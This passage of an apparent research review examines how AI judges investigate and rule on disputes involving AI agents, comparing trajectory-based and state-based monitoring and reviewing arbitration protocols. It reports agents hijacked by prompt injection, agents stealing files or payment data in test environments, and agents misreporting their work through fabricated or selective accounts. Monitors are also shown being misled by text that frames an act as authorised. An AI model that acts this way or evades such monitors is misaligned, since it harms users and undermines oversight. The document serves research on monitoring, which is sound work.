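Some checks will fail because a company refuses access or a record no longer exists. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives a rule for this. The judge lists confirmed violations and, separately, required facts that are still unknown. Any confirmed violation leads to a negative verdict, even if other facts are missing. If no violation is confirmed but a required fact is unknown, the case is unresolved. The judge can clear the accused only when both lists are empty and it has met any further conditions for that kind of case.

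Suppose the travel firm also accuses the hotel's agent of secretly changing the terms, and the hotel withholds the change history. Under this rule, the model can neither convict nor clear the agent.

### What planning, tools and memory contribute

You et al. divide planning into deciding what to check and deciding how to check it. In the hotel case, the model first realises that the terms may have changed and decides to check them. It then decides to get the change history from the database instead of asking the hotel's agent.

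Planning is difficult because a model often can't tell how useful a check will be before trying it. For example, one task in VeriCUA required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

Untrained judges using the same procedure, from a 4-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4, agreed with the true outcome in 68–70% of cases on average across three benchmarks. Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference. Wang and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own attempts at verification and raised its agreement to 74%, the best result of any judge, though it was still wrong in about a quarter of cases. A trained model with only 1 billion parameters reached 72%, slightly better than any untrained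 judge. Choosing checks well therefore seems to be a skill that developers can train separately from general ability. However, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by about 8 points on desktop tasks and only about 1 point on web tasks.

Some judges also write or refine their own criteria as they work, which You and colleagues treat as the most advanced stage of these systems. This may be useful for grading an essay, but it is risky in a dispute, where the contract or instruction supplies the rule. A judge that changes the rule after seeing the evidence is no longer applying what the parties agreed to.

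A model can use tools to collect evidence, as when it queries the booking database, or to check a result, as when it runs a short program to multiply 15 rooms by 150 dollars. Checking a result can catch mistakes in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't add any facts about the case.

The model keeps its findings in memory while it investigates. The date of the hotel's message means little until several steps later, when the change history shows that a fee was added the day after it was sent. In very long investigations, the model may have to summarise or filter its earlier notes, and a detail like this could easily get lost.

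Most of the judges in the survey remember only the current case. A few keep lessons from earlier ones, which might make verdicts more consistent but could also leak confidential records or repeat old mistakes. Tests of one early system found little benefit from its memory and some risk of carrying errors forward, according to You and colleagues.

### Do these abilities lead to better verdicts?

The November 2026 edition of the survey compares five agentic judges, meaning judges that carry out explicit checks, with three plain ones that developers had trained to reason before answering. The results are mixed:

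| Benchmark | Best agentic judge | Other agentic judges | Plain judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0–87.6 | 80.1–86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2–66.9 | 70.4–73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8–51.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

TIR-Judge, which can run code to check an answer, was the best agentic judge on all three benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the other four agentic judges did worse than every plain judge.

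This is weak evidence about investigation, because the judges use different underlying models. The benchmarks also mostly have the judge choose the better of two finished answers, so there may be nothing useful to look up. You et al. acknowledge that such comparisons only partly test a judge's search for evidence.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, ran a more relevant test in which they had the same model judge the same cases with and without tools. The benchmark has 516 recorded attempts by agents, some successful and some not, at 155 tasks that involve searching the web, managing files and databases, or editing office documents. For all but the web searches, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state of the environment, so that the judge could inspect it.

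Each judge's F1 score combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of successful attempts that it passed. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so a weaker model with tools can match or beat a stronger one without them. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher with or without tools.

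Shi and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns DeepSeek-V3.2 could take to investigate. Its score rose with the limit in every type of task they tried, but most of the gain came from raising very low limits. Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited most from longer investigations. A developer who has to limit the number of turns should therefore avoid a very low limit, but may lose fairly little with a moderate one.

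More thinking between checks was less useful. GPT-5-mini scored 72 with low reasoning effort, 76 with medium and 74 with high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with its thinking mode on or off.

The overall score hides a weakness that would be serious in a judge of misconduct. On the file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted about half of the failed attempts as successful, whether or not it had tools. The tools mainly kept it from rejecting good work. If a judge of agents had the same error rates, it would rarely accuse an innocent agent but would miss about half of the violations.

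DeepSeek-V3.2 misread what a tool had returned in 56% of its errors on file tasks. In another 37%, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. It omitted a necessary check in only about 5%.

In one of these cases, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, and it left one copy of each in place. The judge found every duplicate pair and considered the correct interpretation of the instruction, yet accepted the agent's interpretation as "defensible and consistent". More searching would not have helped, because the judge already knew what had happened but misapplied the rule.

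### When should the model stop?

A model can investigate for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small agents, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that rated the usefulness of their own search results. After rating five results useless, the agents stopped searching and answered in at most 3% of cases. When the search results were on the right topic but unhelpful, the figure ranged from 2% to 23%. A rule that forced the agents to stop improved their performance, so a developer may do better to enforce a stopping rule than to trust a small model to act on its own ratings.

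Training can also push a judge towards a verdict it can't support. VeriCUA gives unresolved answers its lowest reward, below even wrong answers. That makes some sense for a system that supplies pass or fail signals for training other agents, but an adjudicator trained this way would learn to guess when the hotel withholds its database.

Stopping the investigation too early is probably the greater danger in a dispute. Setia and colleagues found that their judge made about half as many tool calls when it also received the agent's trajectory.

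*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) is a detailed study of the decision to stop investigating. The researchers built a collection called Nautil from 731 investigations into aviation, rail, shipping and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. None of the cases is about agent misconduct, but they are useful here because many official investigations end without establishing a cause, which gives the researchers a standard for when a model should have refused to draw a conclusion.

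Each file opens with a short brief, a few pieces of evidence and a question about what caused the incident. The model sees only neutral titles for the rest of the evidence, typically more than 100 items. It can request up to 12 items at a time over at most 15 turns. At each turn it writes down its current hypotheses, how the new evidence affects them and what it should check next. At the end, it either declares the case closed and gives a cause, citing evidence, or declares it not closed and explains what is missing.

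The main test used 64 cases and left out the server outages because their labels were unreliable. The official reports had established a cause in 23 of the 64 and left it undetermined in the other 41. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers used as their frontier model, identified the right cause in 84% of cases. But in 91% of its answers it presented something as established that the evidence only suggested, and it closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases.

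In one of these 17 cases, a small aircraft failed to climb after take-off and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official report found a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini also blamed the engine and wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but it still closed the case.

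The 91% figure comes from the main grader, GPT-6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in 55% of the same answers. That is still a lot, but the difference means that whether an answer counts as overstated depends partly on how strictly the grader reads it.

### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

Accuracy alone can be misleading here because some organisations close far more cases than others. In this collection, the transport and chemical safety boards usually establish a cause, while the US aviation and vehicle-defect investigations usually do not. When accuracy on cases that should close is averaged with accuracy on cases that should not, a rule based only on the kind of organisation that investigated gets 83% and Gemini gets 79%. A judge of agents could take a similar shortcut by learning that complaints against a certain platform usually fail.

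Bi and colleagues tested whether a model's decision changes when the evidence for it is removed. They made two versions of each of 23 cases that should be closed. In the first, they removed the items that supported closing the case. In the second, they removed the same number of other items. A model that relies on the evidence should leave the first version open and close the second.

In a case about faulty side airbags, the important evidence was a manufacturer's campaign to repair the electrical connectors and a set of crash tests. A model the researchers had trained closed the case when two unrelated items were missing. Without the repair campaign and the crash tests, it treated the remaining warranty claims as a sign of a possible fault and left the case open. The untrained version closed the case even without that evidence.

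The last column of this table gives the results across all 23 cases, as the difference in closing rates between the two versions.

| Model | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Overstated the evidence | Right cause without overstatement | Drop in closing when the key evidence was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 9B model | 81% | 19% | 97% | 3% | 6 points |
| Same model, trained on examples | 45% | 93% | 35% | 43% | 26 points |
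| Same model, with reinforcement learning added | 81% | 85% | 38% | 36% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 91% | 9% | 7 points |

Gemini still closed 93% of the cases whose supporting evidence had been removed. Some of these conclusions might be defensible, since the removed items were the ones GPT-6 Sol had cited, and the remaining evidence could occasionally be enough. With only 23 cases, the difference between Gemini and the trained model is uncertain. The difference is clearer in a set of 20 cases where the researchers found no sign that other items repeated the missing evidence.

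The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, which could see the official outcomes. The training mainly taught the model to be cautious and to base its claims on evidence it had read. It barely improved the model's ability to find causes: the model named the right one in 56% of its answers, up from 54%. When the researchers left out the examples of unclosed cases, the model never left an undetermined case open.

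The cautious model made the opposite mistake, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. It named specific missing evidence in only 32% of its unclosed answers, while Gemini did so in all of its own. In a dispute, the hotel needs an answer like "the change history for these 15 reservations is missing", because it can't work out what to produce from "the case is not closed" alone.

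Reinforcement learning corrected much of the overcaution. The researchers rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to close a case, penalised it for deciding wrongly, and deducted a little for errors such as citing evidence it hadn't read. Its decisions became more accurate but depended less on the evidence, and it discussed alternative explanations in 17% of answers, down from 38%. When the researchers added a reward for well-argued conclusions to every attempt, the model almost stopped closing cases.

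An accident report can leave the cause undetermined indefinitely, but an adjudicator still has to decide whether somebody must pay for the hotel rooms. If the model reports the case as "not closed", the burden of proof can settle that question, but a model that closes every case would never apply it.

### Fetching evidence or reading the whole file

Bi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model judge on the 20 largest files. In one version the model requested evidence as usual, and in the other it received the entire file at the start and had to answer in a single turn. These are the results for the model trained with reinforcement learning, which attempted each case three times.

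| | Fetched its own evidence | Received the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases it should have closed | 93% | 61% |
| Left open cases it should have left open | 33% | 33% |
| Fully matched the main cause | 8 of 60 graded answers | 16 of 56 graded answers |
| Contradicted the official cause | 5 answers | None |

The model closed many more cases correctly when it investigated, but it had less information about what had happened, probably because it had not seen some of the relevant evidence. In a separate count, the version trained only on examples requested about two thirds of the items in small files, but its requests levelled off at 30 to 40 items in files with more than 100.

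The 93% is less impressive than it looks because only two of the 20 cases should have stayed open, so a model that closed nearly every case would do well on the first row. The two versions also had different prompts and different limits on length and turns. The researchers had trained this model to request evidence, so receiving one very long message may have confused it. In six attempts with the whole file, it didn't state whether the case was closed, which counted as a mistake.

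The untrained model changed in the opposite direction. When it fetched evidence, it closed 70% of the cases it should have closed, and when it had the whole file, it closed 100%. But with the whole file it also closed both cases that should have stayed open, so it was probably just closing everything. On 16 medium-length files, neither method was clearly better.

The hotel dispute has only five sources, so a model could read them all before deciding. With hundreds of logs, it would have to choose which to read, and it could reach a confident verdict without opening the log that contradicts it.

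## What does inspecting the world reveal that the agent's account does not?

A judge that can't read every record may have to choose between the agent's trajectory and the state of the environment. If it reads only the trajectory, it relies partly on text written by the agent it is judging.

Setia and colleagues compared three judges to find out how much this choice matters. All three used the same language model, definition of harm and reasoning-effort setting. The trajectory judge read the agent's tool calls and closing message. The state judge inspected the environment with read-only tools and never saw the trajectory. The third judge had both the trajectory and the inspection tools.

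### Where the cases came from

Two of the three test environments come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which provides simulated systems where agents can do damage without hurting anyone. In one, the agent works in a file system by typing commands, and the harms include copying private files and recording keystrokes. In the other, it uses a web browser, where it might steal saved passwords or corrupt the user's stored payment card details. Setia and colleagues often kept the harm the same but changed how the agent carried it out, for instance by having it copy a stolen file to a different folder.

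The third environment, OS-Harm, consists of 150 recordings of an agent operating a desktop computer. In some, the user asks for something harmful. In others, a document or an email contains planted instructions meant to hijack the agent (*prompt injection*). In the rest, any harm is the agent's own mistake. The state judge could not inspect a live computer here, so it looked at the recorded screens and the files present at the start.

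The researchers also needed a correct answer that didn't depend on any of the judges. For the file system and the browser, they used a separate checker that searched for the harm wherever it might have ended up. For OS-Harm, they used labels from human annotators who had worked from the trajectories. These labels probably favour the trajectory judge, because an annotator would have called a run harmless if the only trace of harm was in the state.

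The researchers left abstentions out of the comparison. This mattered mostly in the browser, where the state judge gave no verdict in 26 of 75 cases. All 26 were harmless, and in 18 of them the judge got stuck repeating the same query. An innocent agent could therefore get no verdict instead of an acquittal, perhaps because no single record proves that nothing happened.

### How many harms each judge found

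The comparison covers 127 real harms. The two single-source judges both caught the same 66. The state judge alone caught another 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught the remaining 18. The table also gives each judge's *recall*, the share of real violations it found.

| | File system | Browser | OS-Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real harms | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Caught by both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
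| Caught only from the state | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Caught only from the trajectory | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Caught by neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Recall of the trajectory judge | 68% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Recall of the state judge | 89% | 95% | 64% | 78% |
| Recall if either verdict counts | 93% | 95% | 77% | 86% |

The state judge did far better than the trajectory judge in the browser, but slightly worse on OS-Harm. When the agent damaged the data stored in the browser, the state judge caught 11 of the 12 cases and the trajectory judge caught none. One likely reason for the difference between the two settings is that a judge can tell what a typed command does by reading it, but can't do the same for a click on a web page.

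The totals depend on the mix of environments, so 78% against 60% is not a general estimate of how much inspecting the state helps. The study is also small. It used one agent model in each environment, and the researchers did not rerun the judges to see whether their verdicts were stable. They also did not tune the state judge's tools and instructions after writing them. None of the study's cases had opposing parties.

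Another weakness in the comparison between the two single-source judges is that the trajectory judge answered in one step, whereas the state judge could plan and run many checks. Some of the state judge's advantage may come from this checking rather than from access to the state.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests checking matters. The researchers gave a model the full transcript of each agent's run, along with the code for the rules a program used to detect violations. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged each case agreed with the program on all 12. When the researchers added the complete server logs to the model's input, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. In a larger set of runs by 14 agent models, the model reading the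 transcripts missed 37 of 96 violations.

A model that reads the logs a party submits may still miss what an investigation would find. Even if the logs record the violation, the model has to find the right entry and apply the rule to it. If the rule is exact, a short program may do this more reliably.

### What the state can prove

Setia and colleagues illustrate the value of inspecting the state with an invented case. A user asks an agent to send a presentation to a message group, and it does. In the trajectory, this looks like a routine internal message. Only the group's membership list, which the agent never opened, shows that one member is outside the company.

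In one of the browser tests, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded that the agent had saved a card, but not that the user's card was gone.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks and judged each run twice. A program checked the final state for specific damage, and GPT-4.1 read the trajectory. Depending on the agent, GPT-4.1 judged 6% to 15% of tasks safe even though the program had found concrete harm. The figure was 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both methods found unsafe behaviour in 49% of that agent's runs that reached a risky point, but they flagged different sets of runs.

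These models are from 2025, and missing evidence doesn't explain all of their misses. Two human experts labelled a sample of 100 trajectories from one agent and called 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 called only 36% unsafe.

### What only the steps can prove

A failed attempt often leaves no trace in the state. In the study by Setia and colleagues, ten harms were caught only by the trajectory judge. Eight of these were OS-Harm runs, three of them prompt injections, in which the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused but left the computer unchanged. A judge that looks only at results would have to clear the agent in all eight.

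Whether that is a mistake depends on the rule. A refused request may still breach a contract that forbids an agent to request a competitor's price list, but a failed attempt may require no compensation under a contract that requires it for damage.

Deletions are also hard to detect from the state alone. In one file-system case, the agent erased some documents, and the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The trajectory contained the delete command, but the trajectory judge did not flag it. Only the judge with both the state and the trajectory called the deletion harmful. A copy of the files from before the run would have shown the state judge what was missing.

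The state judge missed another harm because it looked too early. An agent had installed a program to record keystrokes, but the program had not yet taken effect. The judge with both sources again found the harm.

An agent can break a rule and still produce the right result. Suppose a company requires its agent to check that a customer is eligible before paying a refund. The agent skips the check, but the customer happens to be eligible and gets the correct amount. The payment record and the message to the customer look as they should, and only the list of the agent's steps shows that it skipped the check.

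Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated support desk with 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by inserting one fault into a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the reply in the clean version. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step flagged all 200 and none of the clean runs.

The same model also judged the runs from the customer's request and the agent's reply alone. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. A judge can achieve high recall simply by accusing many agents, so a developer who tests one should always include matching clean runs.

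The step-checking judge's perfect score is also too optimistic. The inserted faults were simple, with one per run. When a language model drove the agent and made its own mistakes, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that an automatic check found faulty. The experiment also covered only one kind of workplace, and a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged nearly every run, faulty or not.

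*GroundEval* (2026) describes a related breach, in which an agent gives an engineer a correct answer taken from a customer record that only sales staff may use. The agent had no right to open that record, even though nothing in the database changed.

### Does the judge compare the account with the recording?

A judge that has the trajectory doesn't always check the agent's account against it. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to an otherwise correct reply in 50 of his faulty runs. In one, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although there was no subscription in the records. The judge went through all six steps, found each correct and cleared the agent.

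Of four such sentences, the judge caught one, an apology that promised a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A developer should probably make this comparison a separate task, with an instruction to match every claim in the reply to a tool call, though Mohammadi did not test that.

Outright fabrication may be fairly uncommon. Ye and colleagues sorted 648 cases in which an agent had failed the same task three times, and the main problem was a report of an action the agent had never carried out in only 2.5% of them. Setia and colleagues once tried to get an agent to confirm a deletion that had not happened, and it refused. The statements in their tests were true but selective. An agent can mislead by describing a copy it made and leaving out that it had no permission to make it, and a judge that looks only for false statements would miss this.

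### An account reduces the search

The third judge had both sources, so it could use the trajectory to decide what to check in the state, but it searched much less than the state judge. On the 150 OS-Harm recordings, it made an average of 7.4 tool calls per case to gather evidence, while the state judge made 18.5. Including calls that only recorded a plan or a finding, the averages were 12.6 and 24.1.

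Both judges had the same budget, so the third judge stopped by choice. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared when GPT-4.1 judged half the cases, with an average of 14.9 calls against 25.7. The difference was smaller in the browser (7.3 against 9.8) and slight in the file system (5.0 against 5.8).

A shorter search isn't necessarily worse, because the judge doesn't need to look for the file the agent opened if the trajectory already shows which one it was. Setia and colleagues' claim in their summary that the judge with both sources missed more harms than the state judge is true only in the browser, where it missed two instead of one. On OS-Harm, it caught 42 of the 61 harms and the state judge caught 39. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, they caught 23 and 18 of 30.

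There is therefore strong evidence that a judge searches less when it has the agent's account, but only weak evidence that this makes its verdict worse. The browser tests include one clear example of a worse verdict, in a case involving a payment card. The state judge found the damage, but the same model cleared the agent when it also had the trajectory.

I still expect the shorter search to matter more in a dispute than in these tests. An account gives the judge the kind of early theory that worried Damaska. Unlike the OS-Harm agents, a party to a dispute is trying to win a case, so it has a reason to write an account that steers the judge away from certain records.

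Telling the judge to be sceptical may not be enough. Shi and colleagues instruct a judge that has both sources to prioritise what it finds by direct inspection. On OS-Harm, the third judge was similarly told to look for itself wherever the agent's account was thin, but its search was still only about half as long. A developer could instead withhold the account until the judge has inspected the state, but the study did not test that order.

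### When the account says the act was authorised

The trajectory judge also seemed sensitive to how the task was worded. In two file-copying tasks, the agent ran the same harmful command every time and left the same result. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms when the instructions asked for a simple confirmation of compliance, but only 1 of 6 when they also presented the work as authorised. The state judge and the judge with both sources caught all 6 under both wordings.

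With so few runs, the drop from four to one was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), but the judge's stated reasons are consistent with the drop. Across the file-system and browser tests, the judge described the act as following instructions in 16 of its 31 misses but in only one of its 35 correct findings of harm. The researchers counted these descriptions by searching for key phrases, so the count doesn't prove that the phrases caused the misses.

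The state judge's resistance has a drawback in a real dispute, where the permission may be genuine. If the travel firm did tell its agent to cancel all 40 rooms, the booking database won't show the instruction. A judge that doubts the logged instructions should ask the firm whether it gave them.

### Two verdicts instead of one

Setia and colleagues recommend running the two single-source judges separately and combining their verdicts. If a finding of harm by either judge counts, the pair catches 47 of the 61 OS-Harm violations, five more than the single judge with both sources. In the other two environments, the advantage was only one or two episodes.

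Inspecting the world also produced more *false alarms*, findings of violation where there was none. On 86 harmless OS-Harm cases, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the combined verdict 15. Compared with the trajectory judge alone, the combined verdict found six more real harms and wrongly flagged nine more harmless cases. That may be acceptable for a safety test in which people review every flag, but it is a bad trade if each finding leads to a fine. Some of the state judge's false alarms might be real harms that the annotators could not see in the trajectory, although nobody has checked this.

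The two verdicts can also be used to decide which cases need another look. The judges disagreed in 24 of 147 OS-Harm cases, and the harm was real in 14 of those. An adjudicator that decided only the cases in which they agreed would be wrong in 15% of them, compared with 20% if it decided every case by the either-verdict rule. Agreement is far from proof, however, since 14 of the 85 agents that both judges cleared had done harm.

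*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines a model with fixed rules in a similar way. The rules check for dangerous commands and harmful changes to the state, and the model checks for harm that the rules don't describe. A run counts as harmful if either finds a violation, so the model can't overturn a violation found by the rules.

Fixed rules are reliable only for the situations their author had in mind. The file-system tasks came with ready-made checks, which found 8 of the 44 harms, while the state judge found 39. One check looked for a stolen file in a single folder, so it found nothing when the agent copied the file elsewhere. Setia and colleagues chose routes that the checks did not cover, so we can infer little from the figure about how often such checks miss harm in practice.

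Rules can also be too strict. Hu and colleagues themselves point out that resetting a database may be routine during development but catastrophic in a live system. In the hotel dispute, a fixed rule works well for checking whether the cancellation came after the deadline. It should not decide by itself that the travel firm owes the fee, because the hotel may have waived it in a message the rule does not cover.

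## How does a model decide from what the parties file?

A model that relies on the parties' filings will have the hotel's waiver only if one of the two companies submits it. The procedure around the model has to get the right documents into the file and still produce an answer when one is missing.

### The hotel dispute, step by step

The hotel opens the case with a claim for 6,000 dollars, citing the contract term on late cancellation and attaching its evidence. The service running the case then gives the travel firm notice by delivering the claim and recording the delivery. In its answer, the firm admits that its agent cancelled all 40 rooms after the deadline but says that the hotel's agent had confirmed free cancellation. The model can therefore take the late cancellation as given and concentrate on whether the hotel waived the contract term.

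Each company then files its documents as evidence, reads the other's and replies. The model decides from the resulting file and issues an award, which states who owes what and why. The losing side may be able to appeal, usually within a short period.

If the parties' filings don't settle a fact, the model has to apply the burden of proof, which courts usually place on whoever relies on the fact. The hotel has to prove that the contract sets a fee, and the travel firm has to prove that the hotel waived it. If each company files a different version of the hotel's message and the model can't tell which is genuine, the firm has not proved the waiver and owes the fee.

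This rule needs some adjustment for agents, because the side with the burden often doesn't hold the record. Suppose the hotel replies that its agent had no authority to waive fees. The agent's instructions are in the hotel's log, so the travel firm can't prove what they were. It makes more sense to require the hotel to prove the limit, and probably also that the firm knew about it. Shin's argument supports this, since silence should count against the side more likely to have proof. The companies should agree on these rules before any dispute and put them in the model's instructions.

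A model may also treat an unproved fact as settled, as Gemini often did in the accident study by Bi and colleagues, and so never apply the burden of proof. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the model to answer separately whether the file establishes each fact and which party loses if it does not.

### Silence and half a thread

Suppose the travel firm never answers. Under an automatic default, the hotel gets 6,000 dollars because nobody contested the claim. Under a stricter default, the hotel still has to prove its case by filing the terms of each reservation. If 25 of the 40 allowed free cancellation, it can prove only 15 fees, or 2,250 dollars.

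The stricter default seems safer for agents, because silence may only mean that the notice went to an agent whose owner had switched it off, or that the agent never passed it on. The service should therefore notify the company as well as its agent.

A partial filing is harder to spot than silence. Suppose the message thread has three messages:

1. The firm's agent asks whether it can cancel the group for free.
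2. The hotel's agent replies "free cancellation confirmed".
3. An hour later, the hotel's agent adds that this covers only the 25 flexible rooms.

The travel firm files the first two messages. If the hotel files its own copy of the thread, the model can compare the two and find the third message. If the hotel files nothing, the first two messages look like a clear waiver, and the model awards the hotel nothing instead of 2,250 dollars. The service could require anyone who quotes from a thread to file all of it and sign a statement that it is complete. The firm could still lie, but it could no longer claim that it had only chosen its best evidence.

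### What a hash can prove

In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, Kotecha (2025) proposed a standard set of messages for cases like this one. The claimant's agent files the dispute with an online service, which notifies the other agent. That agent responds by listing what it admits and denies, along with any defences and counterclaims. Both sides then submit evidence, and a panel of models, people or both issues an award in two formats, one for software and one for people.

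The draft has five standard types of evidence: system logs, contracts, communications, financial records and expert reports. Each item needs a timestamp, a signature from whoever submits it, and a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash.

The service also keeps a *chain of custody*, a log of everything that happens to the case. Each event, *e<sub>i</sub>*, gets a hash that also covers the hash of the event before it:

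$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone alters an old event, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next event. Anyone can find the mismatch by recomputing the hashes and checking the signatures.

This chain begins when the claimant files the dispute, so it cannot show what happened to the evidence earlier. The travel firm computes the hash from whatever it chooses to submit, so its submission will pass every check even if it leaves out one of the three messages or forges one.

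The agents would get better protection if each message included a hash of the one before it. Removing the second message would then break the link to the third. Removing the third would still leave a valid chain of two, so the hotel or an outsider needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

The panel may ask for more evidence or clarification. In the hotel dispute, it could ask both companies for the complete thread. But it cannot compel disclosure, and the draft sets no penalty for refusing. Kotecha also leaves the legal procedure, the models' methods and the enforcement of awards to others. The draft therefore has no burden of proof or fixed deadlines, and it allows a default judgment only if the service's own rules do.

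### A proven step may still break the contract

Stone argues in *ADRP* (2026), a proposal for an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, that even a complete and genuine record would leave many disputes unresolved. A signed log can prove that an agent booked a certain room at a certain time, but not that the customer had asked for that room. Stone reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, concern an ambiguous specification rather than whether something happened, but the draft cites no particular study for the figure.

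Stone therefore separates disputes that software can settle by a fixed calculation from disputes about meaning or quality. Software can check whether a signature is valid or whether the agent's authorisation had expired, while arbitrators decide whether the result matched the order. In the hotel case, the arbitrators would decide what "free cancellation confirmed" meant.

The buyer can attach automatic checks to the order, such as a required city or a maximum price, so that the software decides some questions instead of the arbitrators. If a delivery passes every check, the software closes the dispute. The draft is inconsistent about a delivery that passes every check but is still unfit for its intended purpose. One provision sends the buyer's complaint to arbitrators, and another resolves it automatically.

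This approach depends on how well buyers write their checks. Stone developed the design with a panel of agents, two of whom dissented on this point. One estimated a 25% chance that a typical order would have good enough checks, and the other estimated 35–45%.

The draft includes a worked example about a $250 hotel booking. A small company asks its agent for a room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent books one in Maine. The record of the booking is valid, and the order has no automatic checks. A panel of models finds that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the company meant Oregon. It returns $175 to the company and gives the other side $75.

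The company directly stated what it meant only in its claim, which it wrote after the booking went wrong. The panel also splits the money without applying a burden of proof, much as Block and Parker's human referees tended to split the stake. A split may be fair when an unclear order caused the problem. But if panels split the money whenever they are unsure, a party with a weak case gains by filing it.

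### Deadlines and the power to ask

Under Stone's draft, panels of models decide disputes over transactions worth up to 1,000 dollars, and human arbitrators decide larger ones. The 6,000-dollar hotel dispute would go to human arbitrators. If the firm had booked each room in a separate transaction, models could have decided 40 disputes of 150 dollars each.

For the smaller disputes, the buyer has 72 hours to object, the models have 4 hours to rule, and the loser has 12 hours to appeal. The limits for larger disputes are 14 days, 24 hours and 48 hours. An agent can flag a problem, but only its owner, or a delegate named in advance, can file a dispute or an appeal. A company whose staff leave on Friday evening could easily miss the 12-hour deadline for appeals.

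If the buyer raises no objection in time, the seller gets the money. The draft has no such rule for a seller who ignores a claim, and it doesn't define a formal answer to one. It is also inconsistent about what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. According to a table, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The recommendation is safer because, as Stone recognises, someone could otherwise win money by overloading the arbitrators.

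Under the protocol, arbitrators can send only rulings, so they cannot ask the travel firm for its third message, even if the second one looks incomplete.

This table compares the two drafts with the procedure of the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers private disputes. Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) are already in use.

| | Kotecha | Stone | American Arbitration Association |
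|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Models, people or both | Models up to 1,000 dollars, people above that | One person, who starts from a model's draft |
| Evidence | Any type, with a hash, timestamp and signature | Up to 20 files and 10 MB in total | Written statements, exhibits and legal authority |
| Time to answer a claim | Left to the service's rules | No answer stage | 10 business days |
| If the other side ignores the claim | Default judgment possible | No rule | The case continues if that side has agreed to the procedure |
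| Power to ask for more evidence | Yes | No | No express power |
| Appeal | No appeal stage | One, to five new arbitrators | None within the procedure |

Both drafts are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that people can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Neither is an adopted standard. Each author works for a company with an interest in the result. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs a service based on the first draft, which expired on 17 April 2026, apparently without a replacement. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would publish the list of approved arbitrators under the second. Stone's draft remains active until 8 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its April 2026 version was intended to become a standard, but the September revision is intended only to be informational.

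### A model drafts and a person signs

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also takes commercial cases. Each case must have only two parties and rest entirely on documents, and both parties must agree to the procedure. The rules make no special provision for disputes about agents, but they show how a model that reads the parties' files works on real cases.

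The claimant files its evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant can reply once. Each side has 10 business days per step. The model summarises the submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries or comment on them. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator, whom the model selects from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. If both sides use all their time, a case without a counterclaim takes about nine weeks, plus the time for comments.

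Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the model and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit. If the travel firm agreed to the procedure and then submitted nothing, the model and the arbitrator would decide from the hotel's file alone. The arbitrator could still reject the hotel's claim if the documents didn't support it, because the rules don't give the hotel an automatic win. If the hotel filed nothing after its initial claim and the firm had no counterclaim, the association would close the case.

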